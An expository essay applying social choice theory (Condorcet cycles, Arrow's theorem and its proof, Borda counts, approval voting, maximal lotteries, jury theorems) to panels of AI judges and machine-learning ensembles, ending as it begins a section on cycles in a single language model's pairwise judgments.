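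No parliamentary election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. One presidential election did, Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also looked for cycles below the winner. Of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates in all the elections, only five (0.06%) were cyclic. At the impartial-culture rate of 8.8%, we would expect about 710.

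These are survey ratings rather than votes, and the researchers had to make some assumptions, such as that people who didn't rate a party liked it least. Using the party's median rating instead sometimes changed the winner but didn't meaningfully change the number of cycles. The researchers also resampled each election's respondents 10,000 times, and in 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no sample produced a cycle without a winner.

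Impartial culture predicts far too many cycles because voters' rankings are not evenly spread. Barbaro and Kurella rejected an even spread of rank positions for 1,422 of the 1,429 parties and candidates. Voters generally gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale, and this distance alone accounted for about half the variation in ratings. As a result, voters seldom put the centrist party last. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings of three leading parties in the 2017 Dutch election.

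Strict single-peakedness and value restriction still fail in these data, since a large sample contains almost every possible ranking. One political dimension is also usually not enough to describe the ratings. A statistical analysis found that 34% of the elections needed two dimensions and another 49% needed three. In more than one dimension, voters' preference for nearby parties no longer guarantees a Condorcet winner. The important condition seems to be that voters' rankings are sufficiently alike, even if there are many exceptions.

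Close results don't necessarily mean a group is near a cycle either. In the Dutch survey, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle if D66 still beat GroenLinks. But the only strict ranking that helps reverse both puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, and just 50 of the 938 respondents held it. Most additional voters with other rankings would cancel out at least part of the change.

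Other studies have found occasional exceptions. Barbaro and Kurella mention two elections that probably had cycles, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Cycles may also arise in legislatures, where there are fewer voters and the options are often amendments to a bill. Harrison-Trainor cites Riker's argument that amendments to a 1953 farm spending bill formed a cycle in the US House of Representatives, and also cites similar findings from Sweden and Norway.

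Unlike a national electorate, a panel of AI judges may have only a few members, and its options may have no obvious equivalent of left and right. Some evidence on how much a similar structure would help a small group comes from work by Brandt and Seedig, cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, a 2015 paper on voting by lottery. They studied 15 voters with spatial preferences, which means roughly that each voter prefers the options closest to its own position. With three options, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases, compared with 92% under impartial culture. With 50 options and spatial preferences, one existed in only 59%.

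## Arrow's theorem: its conditions and why they conflict

Majority voting on pairs sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking, so we might look for a rule that always produces a ranking. Condorcet, Borda and Lewis Carroll each studied particular rules. In 1951, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, the American economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a good rule might need and asked which rules have all of them. He proved that no rule has them all when there are three or more options.

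### The statement

The theorem is about rules that turn a profile into a preference relation for the group. There must be at least three options and at least two agents, and the number of agents must be finite. Rankings may contain ties. No rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of rankings.
- Group ranking: the result is always complete and transitive.
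- Weak Pareto (after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto): if every agent strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each agent orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the group also orders x and y the same way in both.
- No dictator: there is no agent whose strict preferences the group shares on every pair and in every profile.

### The conditions for a panel of models

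Suppose three language models each rank several patches for a software bug, and a program combines the rankings.

Unrestricted domain makes sense if the developer has to choose the rule before she knows how the models will rank the patches. With three patches there are 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three models can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and the program has to handle them all. A program that hands the decision to a person whenever the majority relation contains a loop violates this condition. The condition is stronger than necessary if the models' rankings are always single-peaked along a known line, because the rule then doesn't need to handle any other profiles.

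The group ranking condition fails when the program reports a loop. According to *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin, 2024), Arrow didn't believe that a society really has preferences. He thought of the group's ranking as a contingency plan. Here, that means the developer can try the second-ranked patch if the first breaks something else. Arrow also argued that transitivity keeps the outcome from depending on the order in which options are compared. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then C wins a contest that starts with A against B, while A wins one that starts with B against C.

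Weak Pareto fails if all three models prefer patch A to patch B and the program ranks B higher. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* describes two ways a developer could cause this by accident. One is to have the program always rank a fixed option, such as "change nothing", first. The other is to distrust one model so much that the program always outputs the reverse of that model's ranking, which contradicts all three models when they agree.

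A program that copies one model's ranking and discards the others has a dictator. Zhao and colleagues found many multi-agent systems that work this way, with one designated agent deciding. But Arrow's definition concerns only whose preferences match the group's, so a "dictator" may have no power at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Zelig, a committee member who adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority, so the result always matches Zelig's ranking. In a majority vote among three models, one that repeats another's answer would be a dictator in the same sense. Unrestricted domain rules out this kind of dictator because it includes profiles in which the copier disagrees with both of the others.

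Independence is the hardest condition to grasp. Compare these two profiles:

| Agent | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

In both profiles, agent 1 prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A. Independence therefore requires the group to order A and C the same way in both, even though B has moved in every ranking. Majority voting on pairs always does this. A rule that gives points by rank may not, because moving B changes the points that A and C receive.

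Independence allows the rule to use facts about A and C other than the agents' preferences, such as what each patch costs to run. It applies to the rule, not to the agents. A language model might prefer A to C when the prompt contains only those two patches, and C to A when the prompt also includes B. That reversal would change the profile, but it wouldn't show that the rule violates independence.

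### The proof

A set of agents is decisive for x over y if the group strictly prefers x to y whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other agents prefer. Under majority voting with five agents, any three agents are decisive for every pair. Weak Pareto makes the whole group decisive for every pair. A dictator is a decisive set with one member. The proof assumes the first four conditions, starts with the whole group, and removes agents from the decisive set until one is left.

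Independence lets us generalize from a single profile. Suppose that in one profile everyone in a set G prefers x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the group prefers x. The group must then prefer x in every profile with the same division over x and y, because nothing else in the rankings may affect that pair. We then say that G wins x over y when opposed.

The first step is to show that a set which wins one pair when opposed is decisive for every pair. Suppose G wins A over B when opposed, and let C be a third option. Consider a profile in which the members of G rank the options A, B, C, and everyone else puts B above both A and C. The group prefers A to B because G wins that pair, and B to C because everyone does, so by transitivity it prefers A to C. We assumed nothing about how the agents outside G order A and C, and by independence the position of B can't affect the group's ranking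 of that pair, so G is decisive for A over C.

That argument replaced the second option of the pair, and a similar one replaces the first. Let the members of G rank the options C, A, B, while everyone else puts both B and C above A. Everyone prefers C to A, and G's preference for A over B prevails, so the group prefers C to B. The agents outside G could have ordered B and C either way, so G is decisive for C over B.

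We can alternate these two moves to extend G's decisiveness from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, B over A, C over A, and C over B. G is therefore decisive for all six ordered pairs. If there are more than three options, the same moves extend this to every other pair.

The second step is to show that a decisive set with two or more members always contains a smaller decisive set. Divide G into two parts, each with at least one member, and consider this profile:

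| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of G | A, B, C |
| Second part of G | B, C, A |
| Everyone outside G | C, A, B |

This is the profile of the three-agent cycle, with sets of agents in place of single agents. Both parts of G prefer B to C, so the group does too. There are now two possibilities for A and C:

- The group prefers A to C. Only the first part of G has this preference and everyone else has the opposite one, so the first part wins A over C when opposed. By the first step, it is decisive for every pair.
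- The group does not prefer A to C, so C is at least as good as A. Since B is better than C, transitivity makes B better than A. Only the second part of G prefers B to A, so the second part is decisive for every pair.

Either way, one part of G is decisive. We can keep dividing the decisive part until it has a single member, who is a dictator. The first four conditions therefore rule out the fifth. Most published proofs follow this plan, as Cato notes, and call the two steps field expansion and group contraction.

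Applying the proof to majority voting shows where that rule fails. With three agents, any two are decisive, so the second step implies that one agent alone is decisive too, but no single agent is. The step fails because, on the profile in the table, majorities prefer B to C, C to A and A to B, which isn't a ranking.

The proof also works when nobody is outside G, so the theorem covers panels of two. Two agents with rankings can't form a majority loop, but ties between them can still prevent a group ranking. In *Sen’s proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, Piggins (2017) points out that the first step requires only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, while the second requires full transitivity, including for ties.

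The number of agents has to be finite because otherwise the divisions might never end. *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) cites Peter Fishburn's theorem that an infinite set of voters can meet the other conditions without a dictator.

### What the theorem adds to Condorcet

Condorcet's example shows that majority voting can produce intransitive collective preferences. Arrow's theorem extends this result to every rule that accepts all profiles of individual preferences, respects unanimity, ranks each pair of options independently of the others and has no dictator. Replacing majority voting with another such rule only changes which profiles produce intransitivity.

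D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, shows this for three agents and three options by going through every possible rule. Without ties, a rule could give any of six rankings for each of the 216 profiles, so there are 6²¹⁶ possible rules (more than 10¹⁶⁸). The conditions reduce these to a handful. Independence means that the result for a pair of options can depend only on which of the two each agent votes for. D'Antoni then shows that a rule that respects unanimity and always produces a ranking must treat every pair alike, and must reverse its result if every agent reverses its vote.

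The only remaining choice is which agents get their way when the other two both disagree with them. Each of the three agents either does or does not, so there are eight candidate rules. The list below gives the number of profiles on which each rule produces a cycle, found by counting.

| Agents who prevail when alone | Resulting rule | Cyclic profiles out of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Majority voting | 12 |
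| One (three versions) | That agent is a dictator | 0 |
| Two (three versions) | The group opposes the third agent unless all agree | 12 |
| All three | The minority wins unless all agree | 48 |

Only the dictatorships never fail. D'Antoni calls the third agent in the next row an "inverse dictator", and that rule fails on different profiles from majority voting. Suppose the group opposes agent 1 on every pair of options unless all three agents agree. Agent 1 ranks the options C, B, A, agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. The agents disagree about A and B and about B and C, so the group reverses agent 1's preferences and prefers A to B and B to C. But all three agents prefer C to A, so the group does too, which creates a cycle. Majority voting on the same rankings returns C, B, A.

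The number of candidate rules grows from 128 for four agents to 32,768 for five and more than two billion for six. D'Antoni proves that each one except the dictatorships fails on some profile, and gives a procedure for finding that profile.

### What the theorem does not imply

A voting rule violates a condition if it fails on even one preference profile, so the theorem doesn't imply that cycles are common. Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles in real elections, which is consistent with the theorem.

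Some rules are also worse than others. In the table, the minority rule fails four times as often as majority voting, and most people would object to it even when it works. The dictatorships never return a cycle, but this is because they ignore all but one member of the panel. The theorem does not weight the conditions, so a developer who has to give one up needs another way to decide which matters least for her purpose.

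Groups can still make decisions. The theorem rules out methods that use only the agents' rankings, always produce a ranking for the group, and meet the other conditions. A panel can pick one patch by lot when there is a loop, or combine scores instead of rankings. The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an illusion. Other writers reply that nobody should have required all five conditions.

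*Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* offers a particularly mild reading, in which a group that wants rational outcomes "cannot use procedures intended for unsophisticated, irrational voters". A rule that takes each pair separately makes no use of the fact that every agent has a ranking, which is why majority voting couldn't distinguish the panel with the inconsistent member X from the panel of three consistent agents. On this reading, independence is the obvious condition to question.

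### Arguments for independence

Arrow's arguments for independence are not very convincing. His first was that if a candidate dies after people vote, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But as the philosopher Bengt Hansson objected, this is a different principle, because the voters' rankings stay the same when a candidate dies, whereas Arrow's condition compares two profiles in which the rankings differ.

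His second argument was that we can observe people's preferences only among the available options. This might justify ignoring unavailable options, but independence also excludes preferences about available options other than the two being compared. The political scientist Gerry Mackie illustrates the difference with the 2000 US presidential election between George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader. It seems right that the group's ordering of Bush and Gore shouldn't depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but independence also requires it not to depend on what they thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. The argument from observation is even weaker for language models, because a researcher can ask a model about any option she can describe.

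A better argument for independence is that it limits control of the agenda. Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory* (2021) explains that if a rule violates independence, the person who chooses the options may be able to decide whether A beats B by adding or removing C. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* (Eaves, 2018) gives software designers an example using the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each ranking. Suppose two agents rank four policies A, B, C, D and a third ranks them C, D, B, A. With four points for first place, three for second, and so on, A gets nine points and C gets eight. If someone removes B, first place is worth three points, and if the agents keep the other policies in the same order, A and C tie with seven points each. A therefore beats C only when B is an option.

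Independence also rules out spoilers, which are options that can't win but change who does. Maskin considers 100 voters in an election with three Republican candidates from 2016. Forty rank them Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump has the most first places and wins under plurality voting, although 60 voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25 voters who rank Rubio first moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would have 60 first places and win. No voter's order of Trump and Kasich has changed, so plurality voting violates independence. A panel of models could face the same problem if two similar outputs split the first places.

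### The main challenge and a reply

Maskin accepts that a good rule should prevent this kind of vote splitting, but he argues that independence is stronger than necessary and discards useful information. His example compares two profiles of 100 voters under the Borda count, which gives three points for first place, two for second and one for last.

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
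| 45 voters | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| 55 voters | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Points for A | 245 | 245 |
| Points for B | 210 | 255 |
| Points for C | 145 | 100 |

Each voter ranks A and B in the same order in both profiles, but the Borda count puts A first in one and B first in the other, which violates independence. C isn't a spoiler here, because nobody ranks it first in either profile, so it takes no first places from B.

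Maskin also thinks the change of winner is reasonable. In the first profile, the 45 voters place C between A and B, which suggests that they like A much more than B. In the second, they place A and B next to each other, so the difference is probably smaller. The argument assumes that a voter's utilities for the three options come from a symmetric distribution, which reflects the idea that people choose a voting rule before they know who the candidates will be. For example, if a voter gives each option an independent random score between 0 and 1, the average gap between A and B is 1/2 when C lies between them and 1/4 when it doesn't. Maskin proposes a weaker version of independence that lets a voting rule use this information. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this version together with some standard conditions on majority voting and a mild consistency condition.

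Another objection, from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, is that independence prevents a rule from considering envy. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. This division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's fruit. To find out, we need to know how Ann and Bob compare it with the division in which they swap baskets. Now suppose the group must decide whether to move an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann. Ann will always be in favour and Bob against, so their preferences between these two divisions never change. Independence then requires the same decision every time, even though their tastes determine whether there is envy before the transfer, after it, or both.

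The usual reply is that rules which use this extra information are easy to manipulate. The political scientist Iain McLean wrote, well before Maskin, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability", where I stands for independence. Maskin's two profiles show how. Suppose the second contains the voters' true rankings, so that B wins. If the 45 voters who prefer A pretend to like C more than B, they turn it into the first profile, and A wins because their false report looks like evidence of a strong preference. When critics raised this problem with Borda, he reportedly answered that his method was for honest people.

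This reply is reasonable, but independence doesn't prevent manipulation by itself. Majority voting on pairs satisfies independence, and Eaves describes how one agent can use it to block a decision. Suppose the first agent ranks three policies A, B, C and the second ranks them C, A, B. If the third agent's true ranking is B, A, C, then A beats each of the others by two votes to one. But if it reports B, C, A instead, C beats A, which creates the standard cycle and leaves no winner.

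How much independence matters for a panel of models therefore depends on how the panel works. If the developer chooses the options and the models have no stake in the result, nobody has much reason to misreport a ranking, and Maskin's case for using the extra information is fairly strong. His case is weaker when the agents represent competing users, when an agent can add its own options, or when the options are several outputs from the same model. Ten nearly identical outputs ranked between A and B would make the gap between A and B look large under the Borda count, even if it only reflects how many times the developer ran the model.

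## What an ensemble gives up to escape Arrow's theorem

Any rule for combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions, so a developer has to choose which one to give up. The harm this does varies a lot from one condition to another, and it also depends on whether the agents are expressing preferences or trying to find a right answer.

### Points by rank

The Borda count always puts the options in order, respects unanimity and treats all agents equally, but it gives up independence. With three options, we can give each agent's first choice two points, its second choice one point and its last choice none. Suppose five agents have these rankings:

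| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |

B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. Removing C, which came last, makes A beat B by 3 points to 2.

A reversal caused by removing an option doesn't strictly violate independence, but the same reversal happens if C stays and the two agents who rank it second move it to last. A then has 8 points and B has 7.

Every agent prefers B to C, so none has a reason to choose C, but an agent that wants B to win can benefit from adding options like C. If all five agents rank the extra options directly below B, each option adds two points to B's margin over A. B loses by one point when A is the only rival, wins by one when C is added, and wins by five with three such options. A model could therefore help its best output win by also submitting several weaker versions of it.

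The developer can reduce this problem by fixing the list of options in advance and removing near-duplicates, but someone must then decide what counts as a duplicate. If C is a real alternative, its place between B and A may also be useful information, as Maskin argues.

### One deciding model

Giving one model the final say avoids cycles as long as that model has a ranking, but it makes the model a dictator, and the group's result inherits all of its faults. Tillmann points out that when a judge with position bias settles a debate, the bias passes on to the final answer. The group loses less if the other models would have added little, as with Kohli's nine judges.

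Many systems use an orchestrator, a model that reads the other agents' proposals before it decides. Whether the orchestrator is a dictator in Arrow's sense depends on whose rankings we count as inputs. If its own final ranking is one of them, it is a dictator, even though it reads the other proposals first.

We could instead treat the orchestrator as the rule that takes the other agents' rankings and returns one for the group. Arrow's theorem then applies to the orchestrator, even if it is a language model rather than a formula. If it returns a ranking for every profile and never overrules a unanimous panel, it must either follow one agent every time or violate independence.

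An ensemble can fall outside Arrow's theorem in two ways. The theorem assumes that the same profile of rankings always gives the same result, but a language model's reply can vary between samples. It also assumes that the result depends only on the rankings, whereas an orchestrator that weighs the agents' arguments uses other information, which may well be useful.

### Averages of scores

Averaging scores always gives an order, but the scores have to mean the same thing across agents. In the earlier example, two agents gave A a 6 and B a 5, while a third gave A a 1 and B a 9, so B had the higher average. If the third agent had used a narrower scale, with every score divided by eight, its ranking would be the same, but A would win by about 4.0 to 3.7.

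Adding a constant to all of one agent's scores doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts every option's average equally. The agents' scores therefore need a common unit but not a common zero point. A one-point gap from one agent has to represent the same difference in quality as a one-point gap from another.

*Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) calls the lack of a common unit "informational incomparability". Suppose a new system for diagnosing COVID-19 improves on the old one by the same measured amount at one hospital in Baltimore and another in Thailand. If we can't say that these improvements are equal, we can't add them up. The same problem arises when a developer asks several language models to score an essay out of ten, since the prompt rarely defines what a point is worth.

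One possible repair is to stretch each model's scores so that its favourite option gets 1 and its least favourite gets 0. This imposes a common unit, but the unit now depends on which options are available. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example with two agents and three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second agent | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
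| Total | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |

A wins. If the first agent raises its score for B to 1/2, B wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although neither agent has changed its order of A and B. Removing C from the original example also changes the result. After rescaling, each agent gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other option, so A and B tie.

Probabilities have a natural common unit, but averaging them still violates independence. Kedziora (2024), in *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles*, describes three decision trees, which are simple models that sort inputs by a series of tests. Each tree gives a score to each of three labels, and the ensemble predicts the label with the highest average. The trees give these scores for two similar inputs:

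| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, first input | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Tree 1, second input | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Tree 2, both inputs | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Tree 3, both inputs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average, first input | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.203 |
| Average, second input | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.197 |

The ensemble predicts label 1 for the first input and label 2 for the second, although each tree ranks the labels in the same order both times. Kedziora calls this a form of instability. It seems harmless if the scores are accurate probabilities, because the rise from 34% to 36% is evidence for label 2 and the averages were already almost equal. It's more worrying if the scores are arbitrary, because a meaningless change in one model's scores can change the prediction.

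### Limiting what the agents can report

A rule that handles only some profiles can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. For example, majority voting does so with an odd number of agents whose strict rankings are single-peaked. But it is hard to know in advance that no other profile will turn up. Muandet notes a similar problem in machine learning, where researchers often assume that different sources of data share some structure but can't easily test this. A developer could add a backup rule for the remaining profiles, but the combined rule would then cover every profile, so it would have to violate another condition.

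She can also ask the judges a simpler question, whether each output is acceptable, and rank the outputs by how many judges accept them. Brandl and Brandt point out that this method, approval voting, gives the same ranking as majority voting when agents divide the options into only two levels.

Judges who accept both A and B, or neither, don't affect the difference between the two options' approval totals. A's lead is therefore the number of judges who accept only A minus the number who accept only B, which is also its margin in a direct vote. Each option has a single total, so there can't be a cycle, and the judges' opinions of C don't affect the comparison between A and B.

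A panel that grades outputs pass or fail can satisfy independence, respect unanimity and have no dictator. But its judges can't report which of two acceptable outputs is better. If each agent in the standard three-agent cycle passes its top two outputs, all three outputs get two passes and tie.

The judges also have to apply a fixed standard. If a judge accepts an output because it looks good next to a poor one, removing the poor one may change the judge's verdict on the other. Showing the judge one output at a time should help, though the judge then needs a clear standard to apply.

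### Giving up a transitive group ranking

Relaxing transitivity a little doesn't help much. Suppose we require only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, and not its ties. The group could then prefer one option to another only if every agent does, and otherwise be indifferent. This rule never produces a cycle, but any agent can block any strict group preference. If 99 of 100 agents prefer A to B and the last one doesn't, the group is indifferent between them.

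Brandl and Brandt conclude from a long literature that rules of this sort usually bring back a weak form of dictatorship or break another important condition. AI systems that require a consensus face a similar difficulty. Tillmann notes that their debates can stall and that almost all the systems he reviewed end debate after a fixed number of rounds.

A more radical approach is to accept the cycle and let the group choose a lottery over the options. To compare a lottery with option X, we average the margins by which the lottery's options beat X, counting defeats as negative and weighting each margin by that option's probability. The lottery is maximal if this average is at least zero for every option X.

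In the three-agent cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by one vote. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three options. The lottery's average margins are:

- against A: c − b
- against B: a − c
- against C: b − a

None of these can be negative, so c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, which means the three probabilities are equal. The only maximal lottery therefore gives each option a one-third chance. Any fixed choice would lose to another option, but no option has a positive expected margin against this lottery.

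The probabilities are unequal when the margins differ. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates who must choose between four budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The fourth budget, D, narrowly beats B but loses heavily to A and C. The maximal lottery gives A and B one sixth each, C two thirds, and D nothing. (In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.)

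The delegates can use the probabilities as weights to mix the budgets instead of drawing lots. The mixed budget is 25% education, 26.7% transport, 30% health and 18.3% military. A panel of agents could divide computing time between several experiments in the same way.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In the Borda example above, A is therefore certain to win whether or not C is available. In the budget example, withdrawing D leaves the result unchanged. Brandl and Brandt also note that no one can manipulate the choice by adding proposals very similar to existing ones.

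Ma and colleagues use maximal lotteries to compare AI agents. They estimate the margins separately for each context, such as a task or a group of users, and can lower the probability of agents that are expensive to run. Every agent with a positive probability counts as a winner, so they don't need to draw one at random.

### The case for intransitive group preferences

Brandl and Brandt argue that economists want transitivity mainly because it guarantees a best option. If the group can choose any mixture of the options, a best mixture always exists even without transitivity, as long as preferences are continuous and convex. Continuity means that a small enough change in the mixtures doesn't overturn a strict preference. Convexity means roughly that if two mixtures are both better than a third, any combination of the two is also better than the third.

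The resulting choices are also consistent in some useful ways. If the group chooses a mixture from a large set, it also chooses that mixture from any permitted subset that contains it. If the group chooses the same mixture from each of two sets, it also chooses that mixture when the sets are combined.

Their main theorem turns Arrow's impossibility into a proof that, in their framework, exactly one method treats all agents equally and satisfies both independence and a Pareto condition. This method compares single options by majority vote, so cycles can still occur, and the mixtures it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

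A common objection to cyclic preferences is that a trader can exploit them with a "money pump". A group that prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with. Brandl and Brandt reply that this works only because the trader offers the options separately. A group that could choose from all the mixtures at once would pick the best one and have no reason to pay for a swap.

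The reply works well when the group is dividing money or time. It's less convincing when a random draw has to select one option, because in the three-agent cycle a majority could still vote to replace whichever option is drawn. The panel therefore has to commit to accepting the draw.

A more serious drawback is the theorem's assumption that each agent prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give it the better option, regardless of how much better. An agent that ranks A above B and B above C then prefers a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to the certainty of B, even if C would be a disaster.

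The impossibility returns with four or more options if the agents instead compare lotteries by expected utility, which accounts for how good or bad each option is, and the group's preferences must take the same form. Maximal lotteries therefore seem risky for a panel whose members disagree about an option that could do serious harm. They may also be unsuitable where users expect the same answer to the same request.

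### When there is a right answer

Arrow's conditions make the most sense when the agents' rankings express preferences. Many AI ensembles instead try to answer a question that has a correct answer, such as a mathematics problem. Condorcet's jury theorem covers such questions when they have two possible answers.

If five agents each have a 70% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That falls to about 32% if each agent has only a 40% chance. Past studies of this problem typically assume that votes are independent and equally reliable (Pitis and Zhang, 2020, *Objective Social Choice*), but a panel of language models may not meet either assumption.

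When agents differ in reliability, a dictatorship can be the best rule. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors and two possible answers. A majority vote is right about 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the best agent. Arrow excluded dictators because he was concerned with people whose preferences all deserve some weight, but an AI agent that is often wrong need not be given any.

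Independence can also be the wrong requirement. In the earlier group of seven agents, three rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. Suppose there is a true ranking and the agents make errors according to the Mallows model, in which rankings further from the truth are less likely. The most likely true ranking is then the one that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons made by the agents. A, B, C agrees with 13 of the 21 comparisons, and no other ranking agrees with more than 11.

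This puts A above C, although four of the seven agents prefer C to A. The votes on B justify this order because they strongly support A over B and B over C. If all seven agents moved B to last place, the most likely ranking would put C first. The agents' opinions of B are therefore evidence about A and C, and a rule that satisfied independence would have to ignore them when ranking A against C. But if the rankings are preferences, there is no hidden ranking to discover, and the four agents can reasonably object to A being placed above C.

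Tillmann overlooks this distinction when he applies Arrow's theorem to multi-agent debate. He treats the agents' solutions as preferences and infers that no optimal way of deciding exists. Yet he says most of the papers he reviewed define problem-solving as giving an answer to a benchmark question, which researchers then compare with the correct one. On that definition, the best rule is the one that is right most often. In principle, it picks the answer most likely to be correct given everything the agents have said. Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude such a rule, since accuracy isn't one of its conditions.

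Tillmann's review includes evidence that some rules do better than others. In one study, weighting votes by the agents' confidence, corrected for overconfidence, worked slightly better than counting them equally. In another, a judge did better than a majority vote on questions the agents still disagreed about after several rounds.

Tillmann's conclusion would follow if the agents ranked at least three options, the system had to return a ranking for every profile, and "optimal" meant meeting all of Arrow's conditions. Even then, a developer who cares more about some conditions than others could have a best compromise. He acknowledges that rules are much harder to compare outside benchmarks, where researchers have no agreed measure of success.

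Some tasks fall between the two cases. Suppose several models predict which of two chatbot replies most users would prefer. Each pair has a right answer, so the jury theorem may apply. But if the users' majority preferences form a cycle, a perfectly accurate panel would report that cycle, and there would be no right answer about which reply is best overall.

### Applications to machine-learning ensembles

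Researchers applied these ideas to ensembles well before language models. In *A Normative Examination of Ensemble Learning Algorithms*, Pennock, Maynard-Reid and colleagues (2000) studied combinations of classifiers, programs that assign inputs to categories. They found that with several categories, only a dictatorship satisfies a set of seemingly harmless conditions, while a weaker set allows only weighted averages. They also showed classifiers trained on stock market data producing standard voting paradoxes.

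Kedziora's more recent theorem concerns an ensemble of at least two models that chooses between at least three labels. It assumes that no single model always decides, and that each model is flexible enough to put the labels in any order. Such an ensemble must sometimes violate at least one of these conditions:

- If every model scores one label above another, the ensemble prefers it too.
- The ensemble doesn't reverse its choice between two labels unless at least one model reverses its own order of them.
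- Removing labels that the ensemble didn't choose doesn't change its choice, and adding labels can't break a tie.

This is close to Arrow's theorem with models as the voters. Kedziora proves that the condition on adding and removing labels is equivalent to transitivity and describes the condition on reversals as a generalization of independence. Averaging scores violates the condition on reversals, as the decision trees showed.

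Training the ensemble to weight its models doesn't solve the problem. If all the weights are positive, the ensemble can reverse its choice even when no model reverses its own. If a weight is negative, the ensemble can choose against a preference that all the models share. If one model has a positive weight and the rest have zero weight, that model is a dictator.

Kedziora says that plurality voting also respects unanimity and violates the condition on reversals, but whether it does depends on how votes are counted after labels are removed. If the original votes stand, two labels that no model put first tie at zero, even if every model prefers the same one, so plurality voting violates unanimity too. If the models vote again on the remaining labels, a majority vote decides each pair. Unanimity and the condition on reversals then hold, but the choices can form a cycle.

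The theorem doesn't show how often an ensemble will violate the conditions. To guarantee that some actual input causes a violation, Kedziora also assumes that every combination of the models' possible scores occurs for some input. This is a strong assumption for language models that tend to make the same mistakes. Kedziora also proves that if every model learns the true order of the labels' probabilities as the training data grow, averaging meets all the conditions in the limit. This result only requires the models to agree with each other, even if they are all wrong, but an ensemble whose models always agree is no more accurate than any one of them.

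Muandet's impossibility result concerns learning from several sources of data, which he calls environments. Suppose researchers have patient records from several hospitals and want to choose one diagnostic model for all of them. Each hospital's data rank the candidate models by their error rates, so the hospitals are like voters and the models are like options. Muandet proves that, with at least three environments, no learning algorithm can satisfy all of the following:

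- Its choices are consistent when the set of candidates grows or shrinks.
- It chooses one model over another if the first has lower error in every environment.
- Its choice from a set of candidates depends only on how each environment orders those candidates.
- Its choice doesn't change if we rescale the errors in each environment separately.
- No single environment always decides.

(Arrow's argument needs only two environments, provided there are at least three candidate models.)

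The title, *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, suggests a much broader result than this. Researchers can still choose the model with the lowest average error across the hospitals. This breaks the condition on rescaling because it uses the size of the errors, which Muandet agrees is reasonable if the errors are comparable. But the condition about how each environment orders the candidates also excludes information about size, so dropping the rescaling condition alone wouldn't be enough. If an error rate is the share of patients misdiagnosed and the mistakes are equally serious everywhere, a fall of one percentage point means one fewer misdiagnosis per hundred patients at every hospital, so there is little reason to accept either condition.

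## Cycles in the pairwise judgments of a single language model

Arrow's theorem assumes that each agent has a ranking, but language models don't always have one. A cycle in one member's choices can cause a cycle in the panel's choices, as happened in the panel with agent X. Several studies have measured how often a single model's pairwise choices fit no ranking, and the reported rates range from under 1% to over 60%, partly because the studies count different things.

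### Counting cycles and the rate expected by chance

When three options are compared in pairs, two of the eight possible patterns of results are cycles, so a judge that flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time.

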